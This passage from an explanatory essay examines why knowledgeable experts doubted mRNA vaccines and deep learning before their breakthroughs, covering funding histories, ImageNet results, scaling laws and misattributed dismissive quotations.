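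The US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) came closest to predicting how people would use the technology. Dan Wattendorf, who ran the DARPA programme that funded it, wanted a way to respond quickly to new diseases. Most of the industry experts he consulted were sceptical, but DARPA lets its managers choose their own projects. IFP dates the programme's support for mRNA vaccines to 2010, while DARPA's own history, *Adept/P3*, gives 2011 for nucleic acid vaccines in general, and other accounts say 2012. In 2013, after a trial grant of $0.7 million, DARPA awarded Moderna up to $24.6 million over five years.

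The Gates Foundation found three mRNA companies through horizon scanning, an organized search for early signs of important change. It looked for methods it could borrow from fields related to infectious disease, such as cancer research. It invested $52 million in CureVac in 2015, gave Moderna $20 million in 2016 and invested $55 million in BioNTech in 2019. Moderna and BioNTech later made successful COVID-19 vaccines, although the BioNTech deal came only months before the pandemic.

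Most of these people expected the technology to work, but few expected its first big success to be a vaccine against a respiratory virus. Karikó wanted to replace proteins, Rossi was working on stem cells, and BioNTech's founders were interested in cancer. Moderna also began with treatments and turned to vaccines around 2013.

### Why doubt was reasonable

mRNA wasn't the first attempt to vaccinate people with genetic instructions. In the 1990s DNA vaccines seemed a better idea because DNA is far more stable. They protected small animals but worked poorly in humans. Matt Winkler, who founded one of the first companies to supply mRNA to laboratories, said that if anyone had asked him back then about injecting people with an RNA vaccine, "I would have laughed in your face".

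Merck, one of the largest drug companies, tried using a harmless virus to carry HIV genes into cells. The vaccine looked promising in monkeys in 1998, and a human trial began in 2004. By 2007 the trial had shown that the vaccine didn't prevent infection, and some evidence suggested it had made infection more likely. Merck then abandoned its entire HIV vaccine programme.

Both comparisons were weaker than they seemed. DNA has to get into the cell's nucleus, which is probably one reason DNA vaccines disappointed, whereas mRNA only has to get past the outer membrane. HIV is also an exceptionally difficult target, because it mutates quickly and attacks the immune system. Merck's failure therefore showed little about whether the same kind of vaccine would work against an easier virus. Johnson & Johnson and AstraZeneca later used closely related designs successfully against COVID-19. But in 2008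 nobody had shown this in people, and an expert who had just watched two similar ideas fail had reason to expect a third to fail.

Vaccines were also not very profitable. IFP cites estimates that a new vaccine cost $200 million to $900 million to develop, took nearly 11 years on average and had a 6–11% chance of getting through clinical trials. An outbreak could be over by the time a vaccine was ready. This happened to Merck with Ebola, and it was one reason the company was slow to start on COVID-19.

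By the mid-2010s Moderna had plenty of money but published little, which made its technology even harder for outsiders to judge. In 2013 AstraZeneca had paid it $240 million upfront for access to what Xconomy's *Moderna Snags $25M DARPA Grant to Fight Pandemics With mRNA Drugs* called "one of the wilder ideas in biotechnology". In 2016 an article in *Nature Biotechnology* compared Moderna to Theranos, the blood-testing company whose technology turned out not to work. Someone with only the public evidence could not easily have told the two companies apart.

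### Was money the missing ingredient?

IFP accepts that the doubts were reasonable but argues that mRNA vaccines could have arrived years earlier. The idea dated from 1988 and the key discovery from 2005. Progress was slow because funding was scarce, and slow progress made the field look unpromising, which kept funding scarce. When governments spent heavily in 2020, the remaining problems disappeared within months. IFP concludes that the field had mainly lacked money rather than knowledge.

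Money made a large difference in 2020. The US government's Operation Warp Speed committed $2.48 billion to Moderna's vaccine and $1.95 billion to Pfizer and BioNTech's, as Chaudhary and colleagues report. The money allowed companies to build factories and make doses before they knew whether the vaccines worked.

Most of the invention happened before Operation Warp Speed began in May 2020. Moderna had the sequence for its vaccine two days after the virus's genome became available in January, and injected its first volunteer on 16 March. Warp Speed's money went mainly into large trials, manufacturing and guaranteed purchases.

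Two of the advances that made this speed possible were recent, and one was the lipid nanoparticle. The field that did the most to develop it, drugs that switch genes off, was well funded. Merck paid $1.1 billion for one company in the field in 2006, but the first of these drugs was approved only in 2018, twenty years after the discovery they depend on. This suggests that more money could have shortened the wait for a way to deliver mRNA into cells, but perhaps not by much.

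The other was a stabilized spike protein. The spike changes shape when it fuses with a cell, and antibodies work best against its earlier shape. Researchers studying MERS, a related coronavirus that appeared in 2012, found a way to lock the protein in that shape with two small changes and published the method in 2017. Stabilization matters less to the argument than delivery, because AstraZeneca's vaccine used an unstabilized spike and still prevented roughly 70% of cases. An earlier mRNA vaccine against a different virus might not have needed stabilization.

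Moderna's finances also fit IFP's account poorly. The company had been well funded since at least 2013, and its 2018 share sale raised $604 million, a record for a biotechnology company, when it still had no product on the market. BioNTech was struggling, however, and its 2019 share sale raised $150 million, little more than half the original target.

Widespread infection during the pandemic also sped up testing in a way that funders could not easily have bought. Pfizer and BioNTech's main trial counted 170 cases of COVID-19 among about 43,000 people in less than four months, enough to show that the vaccine worked. The same trial could have taken years with a rarer disease.

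The best evidence that knowledge mattered comes from CureVac, which had worked on mRNA since 2000. It rewrote the genetic sequence to contain less uridine, without changing the protein, and purified the mRNA carefully rather than using modified building blocks. This was a reasonable choice. *The Critical Contribution of Pseudouridine to mRNA COVID-19 Vaccines* notes that after 2005 some researchers thought unmodified mRNA would be better for treatments that work through the immune system, and some immune stimulation helps a vaccine. CureVac had also found that its purified mRNA produced more protein in mice than the modified kind.

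In 2020 CureVac had lipid nanoparticles, a stabilized spike and a €300 million investment from the German government. Its large trial reported final results in 2021:

| Vaccine | Building blocks | Dose | Efficacy against COVID-19 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pfizer–BioNTech | Modified | 30 micrograms | 95% |
| Moderna | Modified | 100 micrograms | 94% |
| CureVac | Unmodified | 12 micrograms | 48% |

CureVac's trial is hard to compare directly with the earlier ones because it started later, when new variants caused nearly all the infections. CureVac attributed its result to these variants. They probably account for part of the gap, but modified vaccines were much more than 48% effective against some of the same variants, such as Alpha.

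CureVac's dose was also much lower. However, the company chose a low dose because unmodified mRNA causes more side effects, so the dose is better seen as a result of leaving out the modification than as a rival explanation. Two companies' decisions also suggest that the modification mattered. BioNTech tested both kinds in people in 2020 and chose a modified version, and CureVac eventually switched to modified mRNA.

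The 2005 finding therefore seems to be why the vaccines were excellent rather than mediocre, though nobody has run the trial needed to measure how much of the difference it explains. With more money and attention to that finding, an mRNA vaccine might have been ready a few years earlier, perhaps in the mid-2010s. A vaccine in the 1990s seems very unlikely with any amount of funding, because nobody then knew how to calm the immune reaction or deliver the mRNA safely.

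Casadevall doubts that anyone could have predicted which of the thousands of papers behind the vaccines would matter. He is probably right about single papers, but the technology as a whole was easier to judge, at least from about 2010, when the immune problem had a published solution and delivery was improving. DARPA recognized its potential then. Even in 2020, though, experts disagreed until the trials settled the matter. Many preferred the more familiar approach of Oxford University and AstraZeneca, and some people told economists advising the White House that plans involving mRNA were fanciful.

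### mRNA vaccines in 2025 and 2026

The success of mRNA vaccines against COVID-19 didn't end the arguments about them. In August 2025 the US health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., canceled nearly $500 million of federal funding for mRNA vaccine research. Madad strongly criticized the decision in *Why Defunding mRNA Vaccine Research Is a Catastrophic Mistake*. Early in 2026 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) refused to review Moderna's flu vaccine. It reversed that decision a week later, according to Cameron's *U.S. approves Moderna's mRNA vaccine for flu*.

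The FDA's outside advisers unanimously backed Moderna's mRNA flu vaccine in June, according to *Moderna flu vaccine wins unanimous support from FDA panel* (Alvarado, 2026), and the agency approved it in August for people aged 50 and over. *mFlusiva becomes the first mRNA influenza vaccine approved by the FDA* (Shroff, 2026) reports that people given the new vaccine in the main trial had 26.6% fewer cases of flu than those given a standard one. The approval for people aged 65 and over depends on a further trial. The experts quoted in Live Science's *The FDA approved a new mRNA vaccine* cautioned that the decision did not mean the government had embraced the technology.

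A gain of about a quarter over an existing vaccine is useful but much less dramatic than the results of 2020. Moderna's sales had fallen steeply after the pandemic. Its vaccine against cytomegalovirus, a common virus that can harm unborn babies, failed in a large trial in 2025. Moderna's shares, once worth more than $400, traded below $30 for much of that year.

*Cancer vaccine win restores Wall Street's faith in Moderna* (Alvarado and Fidler, 2026) reported that Moderna's market value rose by $45 billion on 19 August 2026. It rose because a melanoma vaccine that Moderna is developing with Merck, and tailors to each patient's tumour, had succeeded. Sahin and Türeci had founded BioNTech to make cancer vaccines 18 years earlier.

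## Why did deep learning surprise most AI researchers?

AI researchers had been able to build neural networks since the 1980s, and many had tried them and moved on to something else. By the mid-1990s, banks were using neural networks to read checks, so researchers had a commercial product to look at, unlike the early doubters of mRNA vaccines. Deep learning still surprised most of them twice, with images in 2012 and with language around 2020.

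### How a neural network learns

A *neural network* consists of simple units arranged in layers. Each unit takes numbers from the layer before it, multiplies each one by a *weight*, adds up the results and passes on a number that depends on the total. The first layer receives the input, such as the brightness of every pixel in a picture. The last layer gives an answer, such as a probability for each digit from 0 to 9. *Deep learning* means training networks with several layers between the first and the last.

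The weights make up most of a network's *parameters*, the numbers that it learns. They start out random, and the usual way to improve them is *backpropagation*. Understanding AI's *Why the deep learning boom caught almost everyone by surprise* explains it roughly like this:

1. Give the network an example with a known answer, such as a picture of a handwritten 2.
2. Compare the network's output with that answer.
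3. For each weight in the last layer, calculate whether raising it slightly would have brought the output closer to the right answer, and by how much.
4. Use those results to make the same calculation for the layer before, and continue back to the first layer.
5. Change every weight a little in the direction that helps, and go on to the next example.

Several people invented backpropagation independently. Geoffrey Hinton, who later became its best-known champion, recalls in an online lecture, *The ups and downs of back propagation*, that he and two colleagues invented it in 1981 but dropped it after getting poor results on the one problem they tried. Hinton went back to it in 1985 and found that it worked pretty well, and the paper they published in 1986 made it popular.

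### Check readers and support vector machines

Yann LeCun worked with Hinton for a year and then joined AT&T's Bell Labs in 1988. He built *convolutional* networks, which use small detectors that each cover a patch of the image a few pixels wide. The network applies the same detector across the whole image, so it needs far fewer weights than one that learns about each part separately. At one point LeCun's system read more than 10% of all checks deposited in the United States, according to a book by Cade Metz that Understanding AI quotes.

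The networks did much worse on larger and more complicated images, while a rival method, the *support vector machine*, was doing well. It compares a new case with the examples in its training set, using a similarity measure that the researcher fixes in advance, and learns only how much each comparison should count. The method came from the same group at Bell Labs. Guyon (2016), in *Data Mining History*, dates its invention to 1991 and describes the group, which included LeCun, as stimulating and competitive.

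Hinton lists good reasons for preferring support vector machines at the time. They took less expertise to use, gave the same results each time and had a much better theory behind them. In 1995 Larry Jackel, who ran the Bell Labs group, bet Vladimir Vapnik, the leading advocate of support vector machines, that by 2000 people would understand in theory why large neural networks worked well on large datasets. Vapnik bet that by 2005 nobody would be using such networks, and both men turned out to be wrong.

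Speech researchers had a similar experience. *From Speech Recognition to Language and Multimodal Processing* (Deng, 2015) explains that the small neural networks of the 1990s never beat the statistical models already in use. Researchers had worked out some of the reasons, including that the corrections calculated by backpropagation tended to shrink towards zero as they passed back through many layers. Understandably, most of the people who knew about these problems switched to other methods.

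Hinton later argued that neural networks had performed poorly because computers were thousands of times too slow, labelled datasets were hundreds of times too small, and researchers started their networks with weights that were too small. He had spent his career on neural networks and so had reason to prefer this explanation, but later results support it. In 1995, however, researchers could not tell a method that needed a thousand times more computing power from one that didn't work.

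Some of the rejection was harder to justify. *Best Practices for Convolutional Neural Networks Applied to Visual Document Analysis* (Simard, Steinkraus and Platt, 2003) mentions that in 2000 the organizers of Neural Information Processing Systems, one of the main machine learning conferences, had noticed that papers with "neural networks" in the title were less likely to be accepted. Yet Simard and his colleagues at Microsoft had just used a simple convolutional network to set a record on the standard test of handwritten digits. Its error rate was 0.4%, compared with 0.6% for the best support vector machine in their comparison. Although the network did better, a lead of 0.2 points on an almost solved problem wasn't going to change many minds.

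### ImageNet and the jump of 2012

Fei-Fei Li was hardly thinking about neural networks when she built the dataset that changed AI researchers' minds about them. Li, who became a professor at Princeton in 2007, had noticed that image recognition programs did better with larger and more varied collections of pictures. She decided to build a collection covering every kind of object people commonly see. A mentor told her she had "taken this idea way too far". Li and her student Jia Deng calculated that undergraduates would need more than 18 years to label the pictures. They cut that to two years by using Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay.

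The result, ImageNet, had 14 million pictures in about 22,000 categories. In 2009 a leading computer vision conference accepted Li's paper but gave it only a poster session, in which researchers stand beside a printed summary of their work and discuss it with people who stop by.

Li then turned part of ImageNet into an annual contest. Programs had to sort pictures into 1,000 categories, and an answer counted as wrong if the right label was not among the program's five best guesses. The figures below for 2011 and 2012 come from the organizers' account, *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014), and the others come from a textbook, *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026).

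| Year | Winner | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 | Support vector machines | 28.2% |
| 2011 | Support vector machines | 25.8% |
| 2012 | AlexNet (neural network) | 16.4% |
| 2014 | GoogLeNet (neural network) | 6.7% |
| 2015 | ResNet (neural network) | 3.57% |
| 2017 | SENet (neural network) | 2.25% |

A trained person gets about 5% wrong. After the second contest, which had fewer entries than the first, Li started to wonder whether the critics were right that the dataset was too hard.

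Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Hinton built AlexNet at the University of Toronto and described it in *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2012, republished in 2017 with a new prologue). AlexNet beat the runner-up, which had an error rate of 26.2%, by about ten points. A single network had an error rate of 18.2%, and averaging five of them lowered this to 16.4%. With extra training pictures, the team reached 15.3%.

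LeCun would have recognized nearly everything in AlexNet. His 1998 document reader had seven layers and 60,000 parameters, while AlexNet had eight layers and 60 million. Krizhevsky trained AlexNet in five or six days on two graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that do many simple calculations at once and that Nvidia sold mainly to video game players.

The team also added some newer techniques. One was *dropout*, which switches off half the units in certain layers at random during training, so that no unit can rely too much on the others. Another was a simpler rule for turning a unit's total into its output, which made learning six times faster in one test on a smaller network. Krizhevsky and his colleagues say that without these techniques they could not have experimented with such a large network or stopped it from memorizing its training pictures.

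Anyone forecasting the 2012 ImageNet result from the previous winners would have been badly wrong. They would have had only one improvement to go on, 2.4 points between 2010 and 2011, and the best 2012 entry other than AlexNet was slightly worse than the 2011 winner. According to *Value-laden Disciplinary Shifts in Machine Learning* (2019), nobody entered a deep neural network in 2010 or 2011, so those contests gave no evidence of how well one would perform.

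Computer vision researchers changed their minds quickly once they saw the result. LeCun stood up after Krizhevsky's talk in Florence and called it proof. Within months, Google paid $44 million for the company that Hinton and his two students had formed, and by 2014 nearly all the contest entries were deep networks.

### What people could have known before 2012

At least four pieces of evidence were available to someone who knew where to look.

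The oldest came from Bell Labs. In 1993 Cortes, Jackel and colleagues, in *Learning Curves*, wanted to avoid wasting weeks of computer time on networks that would turn out badly. They found that the error on new examples followed a simple formula:

test error = a + b / n^α

Here n is the number of training examples, a is the error that would remain with unlimited data, and b and α determine how quickly the error falls towards a as n grows. The team measured the error on a few small training sets, fitted the three constants and extended the curve. They tested the method on an enlarged version of LeCun's digit reader. From three measurements, they predicted that with 60,000 training examples it would make less than half as many errors as the original. After three weeks of training, its measured error was close to the prediction.

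This was a correct numerical forecast that a larger network would benefit from more data. Only the group itself acted on it, and only to decide what to train next. Vapnik was one of the five authors, and two years later he bet that nobody would be using such networks by 2005. His bet didn't necessarily contradict the forecast, because the curves were for handwritten digits and gave no reason to think that a network could learn to recognize a leopard.

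The next sign came in 2009, when Hinton's group trained a network on Nvidia's chips to recognize speech and he was surprised by how good it was. He told a conference of about a thousand machine learning researchers to buy Nvidia cards, then asked Nvidia for a free one, but the company refused. That December he spoke at a Microsoft-funded workshop in Whistler, Canada. Peter Lee, the head of Microsoft's research arm, said the speech researchers there were polite "but not that interested", in a *Wired* article that Low (2014) reposted in *Getting To Know You*.

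Two Microsoft researchers, Li Deng and Dong Yu, had invited Hinton and were willing to try his approach. On a small standard test, the deep networks were only about as accurate as the method Microsoft was already developing. But as the team moved to larger collections of speech, the largest nearly 10,000 times the size of the smallest, the networks' advantage over the industry's usual method kept growing. Deng says the field had never seen this before. Lee remembered an improvement of more than 25%, when 5% would have been a big deal. Google, IBM and others soon confirmed the results. The news had reached the general public by November 2012, when Markoff (2012), in *Scientists See Advances in Deep Learning, a Part of Artificial Intelligence*, described in the *New York Times* how Microsoft's research chief had spoken English to an audience and a computer had repeated it in Mandarin, imitating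 his voice.

Even researchers committed to neural networks disagreed about how much size mattered. Around 2008, Yoshua Bengio advised Andrew Ng, then at Stanford, to work on inventing better algorithms rather than bet on scale. Bengio was one of the most committed neural network researchers in the world, and later shared the Turing Award with Hinton and LeCun for that work. But a chart by Ng's colleagues Adam Coates and Honglak Lee persuaded Ng that scale mattered. It plotted the accuracy of several kinds of model against their size, and all of them improved as they got larger. Ng presented the chart at a meeting in 2010, and it was the main reason he pushed to start Google Brain, Google's deep learning team, according to *Focus on the Future, Learn From the Past*, a letter he wrote more than a decade later.

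The chart was weaker evidence than it may sound, because the models that Coates and Lee published had only one layer of learned features. The results supported making models larger but showed little about whether making them deeper would help.

The last and most direct signal came in 2011, when Dan Cireşan and others in Jürgen Schmidhuber's laboratory in Switzerland used GPUs to train convolutional networks and won several image recognition contests. In one, on German traffic signs, their networks identified 99.46% of the pictures correctly, while human volunteers averaged 98.84%. Krizhevsky's team cited this work. Computer vision researchers could still discount the traffic sign result because signs are flat, brightly coloured and designed to be easy to tell apart, unlike most things in photographs.

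Many researchers also had an objection to neural networks that better results could not overcome. Krizhevsky and his co-authors recall in their prologue that around this time the leading computer vision conference rejected a paper by LeCun's group on the grounds that it used neural networks and so offered no insight into how to design a vision system. Most of the field assumed that someone who understood the task had to design such a system carefully by hand. If the purpose of research was to understand vision, a network that learned everything from examples did not help, even when it worked.

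Some of the evidence was also discouraging. In 2006, Nvidia announced CUDA, software that let programmers use its GPUs for things other than graphics. Investors disliked the expense, and by the end of 2008 Nvidia's share price had fallen by 70%, although that was a bad year for most shares. Downloads of CUDA peaked in 2009 and then fell for three years. An analyst tracking them in early 2012 would have concluded that interest was fading.

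An observer who had combined the four signals in late 2011 would have had good reason to bet on a neural network in the next ImageNet contest, though probably not to expect a ten-point margin. Hardly anyone was in a position to do this, because the evidence was spread over digit recognition, speech, Ng's experiments and a set of fairly obscure contests. It is much easier to pick out now. Deng and his colleagues had also spent years on another kind of deep model, based on how people produce speech, which in 2009 looked about as promising on the standard test and had a more satisfying theory.

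### Language models, 2017 to 2020

After 2012 it was clear that neural networks worked, but researchers could still reasonably doubt how much more they could do. Language seemed much harder than recognizing objects, because it appeared to require reasoning and knowledge of the world.

A *language model* predicts the next word, or piece of a word (a *token*), from the text before it. In 2017 researchers at Google introduced the *transformer*, a type of network designed for translation. At each position in a sentence, it calculates how relevant every other word is and draws most of its information from the most relevant ones. Earlier networks had to read a sentence one word at a time, but the transformer could process all the words in a training sentence at once, so it made much better use of GPUs. It beat the best previous systems at translating English into German by a clear but not astonishing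 margin.

In 2018 OpenAI, then a fairly small research laboratory, used the transformer for a model now known as GPT-1. It had 117 million parameters and learned to predict the next word in text from about 7,000 unpublished books. After OpenAI trained it further on particular tasks, it set records on 9 of 12 tests. A few months later Google's BERT, which learned to fill in missing words instead, did better on many of the same tests and got far more attention.

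GPT-2 followed in February 2019, with 1.5 billion parameters trained on text from 8 million web pages. It could write several paragraphs that stayed coherent, and OpenAI delayed releasing the full version for fear of misuse, a decision some researchers dismissed as publicity. More importantly, GPT-2 could attempt tasks that nobody had trained it to do, though it was often bad at them. When OpenAI prompted it to summarize news articles, its summaries scored barely better than three sentences picked at random from the article. A reader could reasonably take these results as a sign of something new or as evidence that predicting text was not enough.

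In December 2017, researchers at the Chinese search company Baidu reported that errors in translation, language modelling, image recognition and speech recognition all fell smoothly as they added training data. The curves were straight lines on a chart with logarithmic scales, and better model designs usually moved the line down without making it steeper. Bell Labs had seen the same kind of pattern with handwritten digits 24 years earlier. Ng, who had led AI research at Baidu, calls Baidu's result a precursor of OpenAI's scaling laws. Dario Amodei worked on speech recognition at Baidu before he joined OpenAI and helped to lead its work on scaling.

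Carla Zoe Cremer, then at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, interviewed 25 experts in 2019 and early 2020, just before the next jump. She asked whether deep learning could lead to a system that performs like an average adult on tests of the mental abilities needed for economically useful work. The experts disagreed strongly. The optimists mostly talked about scale, and the pessimists about missing ideas. One expert said that people who expected the progress to continue held this belief "as more of a form of religion". Another thought deep learning suited well-defined tasks with plenty of labelled data, which ruled out many of the tasks people care about.

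Cremer compiled a list of 40 limitations of deep learning from the interviews. She also identified five areas that both optimists and pessimists cited in support of their views: abstraction, generalization, models of cause and effect, planning, and learning by intervening in the world. These were specific enough to check later, unlike most arguments about AI from that time. At least one of the 40 limitations, a weakness at building and taking apart sentences by the rules of grammar, had stopped being a serious obstacle within about three years. Twenty-five people can't represent a whole field, but the interviews show that well-informed people could draw opposite conclusions from the same results in 2019.

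Gwern Branwen, a pseudonymous essayist with no position in the field, was at the optimistic extreme. He wrote in *2019 News* that "Scaling is working", and he thought it increasingly likely that training a very large network of simple units on enough varied tasks would produce general intelligence. He admitted that self-driving cars, which used the same methods, were still "a bitter mystery".

In January 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, published what they called *scaling laws* for language models. The simplest was:

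L = (8.8 × 10¹³ / N)^0.076

N is the number of parameters, excluding those that only encode the vocabulary and word positions. L is the *loss*, which measures how badly the model predicts the next token. For a model the size of GPT-2 (N = 1.5 billion), the formula gives a loss of about 2.30, which means the model is on average about as uncertain as someone choosing among ten equally likely tokens. Multiplying the number of parameters by ten reduces the loss by 16%, whatever the starting size. The formula applies when the model has enough data and training time. Similar formulas described the effects of data and computing power.

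OpenAI tested these laws with GPT-3 in May 2020. The model had 175 billion parameters, more than a hundred times as many as GPT-2, and nearly the same design. The loss stayed close to the predicted curve as OpenAI increased computing power a hundredfold beyond the earlier range. But people were surprised that a user could put a few examples of a task into the prompt and the model would often continue correctly, with no further training.

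The scaling laws had not predicted this, because they describe only how well a model guesses the next token. Someone who fully accepted them could still believe that a model with a lower loss would just be a better mimic. LeCun took roughly this view after GPT-3 appeared, comparing scaling up language models to build intelligent machines with building higher-flying planes to reach the moon. He had been right about neural networks for thirty years when most of the field was wrong, so his doubts are hard to explain as prejudice against the method.

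The laws also needed a correction. In 2022, researchers at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, found that Kaplan's team had underestimated how much data a large model should be trained on. GPT-3 was therefore too big for the amount of computing power OpenAI had used to train it. But the basic pattern of smooth, predictable improvement remained.

### Gwern's epistemic trap

Gwern, in *Why Was Deep Learning a Surprise*, asks whether he and nearly everyone else had been wrong to ignore neural networks before 2012 or merely unlucky. He couldn't remember ever seeing a graph that should have convinced him. His explanation is that the field was in an "epistemic trap", which works like this:

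1. When computers are slow and data is scarce, researchers get the best results by building their own knowledge of the problem into the program.
2. A general method that has to learn everything from data does worse under these conditions, although it would improve more with scale. Nobody can see this, because nobody can afford to run it on a large scale.
3. Since it loses the comparisons, it attracts little money and few students. This means fewer results, which makes it look even less useful.
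4. Its supporters say that faster computers will rescue it. They can't prove this, and it sounds like wishful thinking.
5. Computers get cheaper anyway, for unrelated reasons such as video games. Eventually one researcher with an ordinary GPU can afford all the failed attempts that it takes to find the right techniques.
6. By then there is far more computing power available than anyone has been using for the method, so it improves very suddenly.

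With a large early investment, researchers might have skipped some of these steps, since existing supercomputers could have run impressive demonstrations years before 2012. But Gwern thinks they would have needed many failed experiments on those supercomputers to find the right techniques, and nobody would have paid for those experiments without seeing a demonstration first. He concludes that neural networks could not have won decades earlier, whatever anyone had believed.

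The speech results fit this argument well. On a small test, the deep networks did about as well as a method with a lot of built-in knowledge about speech, and their lead over the usual method grew with the amount of data. The Bell Labs team had warned in 1993 that the program with the lowest error on 10,000 examples could be the wrong choice for anyone who had more than 15,000. Their paper also contains something close to the graph Gwern was looking for, though only for a narrow problem.

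Convolutional networks were among the best methods for recognizing handwritten digits from early on, and they still held the record in 2003, when they were deeply unfashionable. Poor results can't explain why reviewers were wary of a method that performed so well, so fashion, or the wish for a better theory, must have played some part.

In 2022, Andrej Karpathy, then head of AI at Tesla, rebuilt the network that LeCun had used in 1989 to read handwritten digits from zip codes. The network had fewer than 10,000 parameters and a training set of 7,291 small images. The original images were lost, so Karpathy made substitutes from a later collection. He then improved the network using techniques from the following 33 years, including dropout, and separately gave it about seven times as much data.

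| Version | Error rate |
|---|---|
| LeCun's original result, 1989 | 5.0% |
| Karpathy's copy | 4.09% |
| Copy with more data | 2.74% |
| Copy with later techniques | 1.59% |
| Copy with later techniques and more data | 1.25% |

The later techniques removed about 60% of the errors without a larger network or more data. They would have been practical in 1989, since they would have lengthened training only from three days to almost twelve. Researchers at Bell Labs could have built a much better digit reader with a page of instructions describing them. This is evidence against the claim that computing power was the only thing missing.

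Karpathy's experiment also shows why these techniques took so long to develop. LeCun's network took three days to train on a 1989 workstation and 90 seconds on Karpathy's laptop. A researcher who kept a workstation running all year could have tried about 120 variations, which the laptop could get through in about three hours. That supports Gwern's claim that researchers needed quick trials before they could find good techniques. Karpathy soon ran out of easy improvements, and he thought that in 1989 he would eventually have needed a bigger computer to go further. However, the experiment tested only digit recognition, which neural networks were already good at, so it doesn't show how the same techniques would have done on photographs.

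The trap explains researchers' surprise in 2012 better than their surprise in 2020. By 2017 computing power was plentiful, and the most general method was winning nearly everywhere. It did not lack funding, yet about half of the debate still concerned what it could never do. The argument is also hard to use for predictions, because supporters of any failing method can say that it only needs more computing power. While the trap lasts, a method that will eventually succeed gives much the same disappointing results as one that never will. Researchers might tell them apart by checking whether a method improves faster than its rivals as it gets more data, which is what Deng and Yu saw in speech recognition.

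A reader who commented on Understanding AI's history of the boom argued that the sceptics were right, because AlexNet's components worked only in combination. Karpathy takes a related view in *Nature of progress in Deep Learning*. He gives most of the credit for AlexNet to the thousands of engineers who made chips faster, hard drives bigger and image search possible, and calls the Toronto team's contribution the "final assembly".

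Before 2012, LeCun's networks had failed on large photographs, ImageNet's two contests had been dull, and CUDA was losing users. Each supplied something the others lacked, so someone who examined only one of them would have been right to find it unimpressive.

The sceptics still had reason to expect more from neural networks, which had been reading checks since the 1990s and succeeded in speech and traffic sign recognition without ImageNet. Many computer vision researchers also went further than saying that the necessary parts didn't work yet. As Krizhevsky and his colleagues describe it, they assumed that no network would ever learn to classify objects in natural images from labelled examples alone. This wrongly ruled out success even once the parts worked and were combined.

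Karpathy asked what could have made AlexNet happen ten years earlier and found it hard to name any one thing. The best candidate is probably the dataset, which Krizhevsky and his co-authors call "the essential missing ingredient". But in 2002 there was no Mechanical Turk to label it and no CUDA to help train a large network on it.

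## Why do knowledgeable people pass over early forms?

Telephone engineers, vaccine experts and computer vision researchers had different reasons for their doubts. Economists and historians have proposed several general explanations for mistakes like theirs, and other researchers have studied how experts score new proposals. This work is better evidence than the popular collections of experts' embarrassing quotations, which are often unreliable.

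### Misquoted dismissals

The favourite example is Ken Olsen, who founded Digital Equipment Corporation, a large American computer maker. In 1977 he supposedly told a convention in Boston that nobody had any reason to keep a computer at home. O'Toole (2016), in *Kenneth Olsen Computer Quote*, traced the line to a 1984 book of experts' mistakes, which cites a 1982 interview with David Ahl. Another quotation researcher, Fred Shapiro, had looked for a record from 1977 and found none.

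Ahl was not a neutral witness, because he had wanted DEC to sell a personal computer. By his account, DEC dropped the plan after Olsen told a company meeting that people had no use for a computer at home. So Olsen may well have said it, though perhaps not in public.

Snopes accepts that Olsen said something of the kind but argues that he meant a central computer that would run the whole house, from the lights to the meals. Olsen gave the same explanation in 2000 and added that his family had used computers at home for years. He was defending his reputation more than twenty years later, so his account also calls for some caution.

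O'Toole also found a less famous remark by Olsen, which *Business Week* apparently printed in 1983: "The personal computer will fall flat on its face in business." O'Toole had seen only a search snippet. If the remark is genuine, it is more useful than the famous one because Olsen gave a reason, which was that office workers wanted to share files and a personal computer served one person at a time. He was right about what they wanted, but local networks soon let personal computers share files.

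The story of Western Union refusing to buy the telephone patent in 1876 has a similar problem. Quartz calls the refusal well documented but doesn't confirm the wording of the scornful memo that people often quote. Short quotations also usually leave out the speaker's reasons, which makes it hard to tell a foolish dismissal from a sensible one that turned out wrong.

### Present performance and the rate of improvement

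Experts usually compare a new technology with an established one at a single point in time. The comparison shows which is better now, but not which is improving faster. In speech recognition, for example, the advantage of deep networks became clear only on larger datasets.

People also extrapolate badly even when they have the numbers. In the 1970s the psychologists Willem Wagenaar and Sabato Sagaria showed people exponentially growing series of figures and asked them to continue them by intuition. Most guessed far too low. The participants weren't experts judging their own field, so the study shows only that the mistake comes naturally.

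Electric cars may be an example. According to Quartz, many analysts argued around 2008 that batteries would never become cheap enough, but battery costs then fell dramatically as manufacturing grew.

The rate of improvement can also mislead. Anyone judging the ARPANET by its modest growth up to 1981 would have underestimated it. mRNA vaccines had no steady trend to extrapolate, because their progress came from a few separate discoveries.

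### Missing complements

The economic historian Nathan Rosenberg argued in the 1990s that even the people closest to an invention usually can't foresee its uses, partly because those uses depend on other inventions that don't exist yet. One of his examples was the laser, which lawyers at Bell Labs were at first reluctant to patent because they saw no connection with telephones. The laser had little use in telephony until engineers developed glass fibres clear enough to carry its light over long distances. Rosenberg noted that the best transatlantic telephone cable of 1966 could carry 138 conversations at once, while the first optical-fibre cable, laid in 1988, could carry 40,000.

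Rosenberg also pointed out that people first judge an invention as a substitute for something they already have. Guglielmo Marconi expected radio to be useful mainly where telegraph wires could not go, such as between ships. He was thinking of private messages between two points, and broadcasting to the public didn't occur to him.

People often have good reason to doubt a technology whose complements are missing. Suppose a technology needs three complements, and each has a 50% chance of arriving within ten years. If they arrive independently, the chance of having all three by then is one in eight.

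The weak point in this calculation is its assumption of independence. Once the main technology works reasonably well, other people can make money by supplying what it lacks. The National Research Council thinks the internet became disruptive only with the browser, and a working network with a million computers on it gave programmers a strong reason to write browsers. Complements can also come from people with no interest in the technology, as lipid nanoparticles largely did for mRNA vaccines and graphics chips did for deep learning.

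### Failed relatives

Experts often judge a new idea by how similar ideas have done. This is usually sensible, and someone with no other information should do it. It goes wrong when the earlier ideas failed for reasons that don't apply to the new one.

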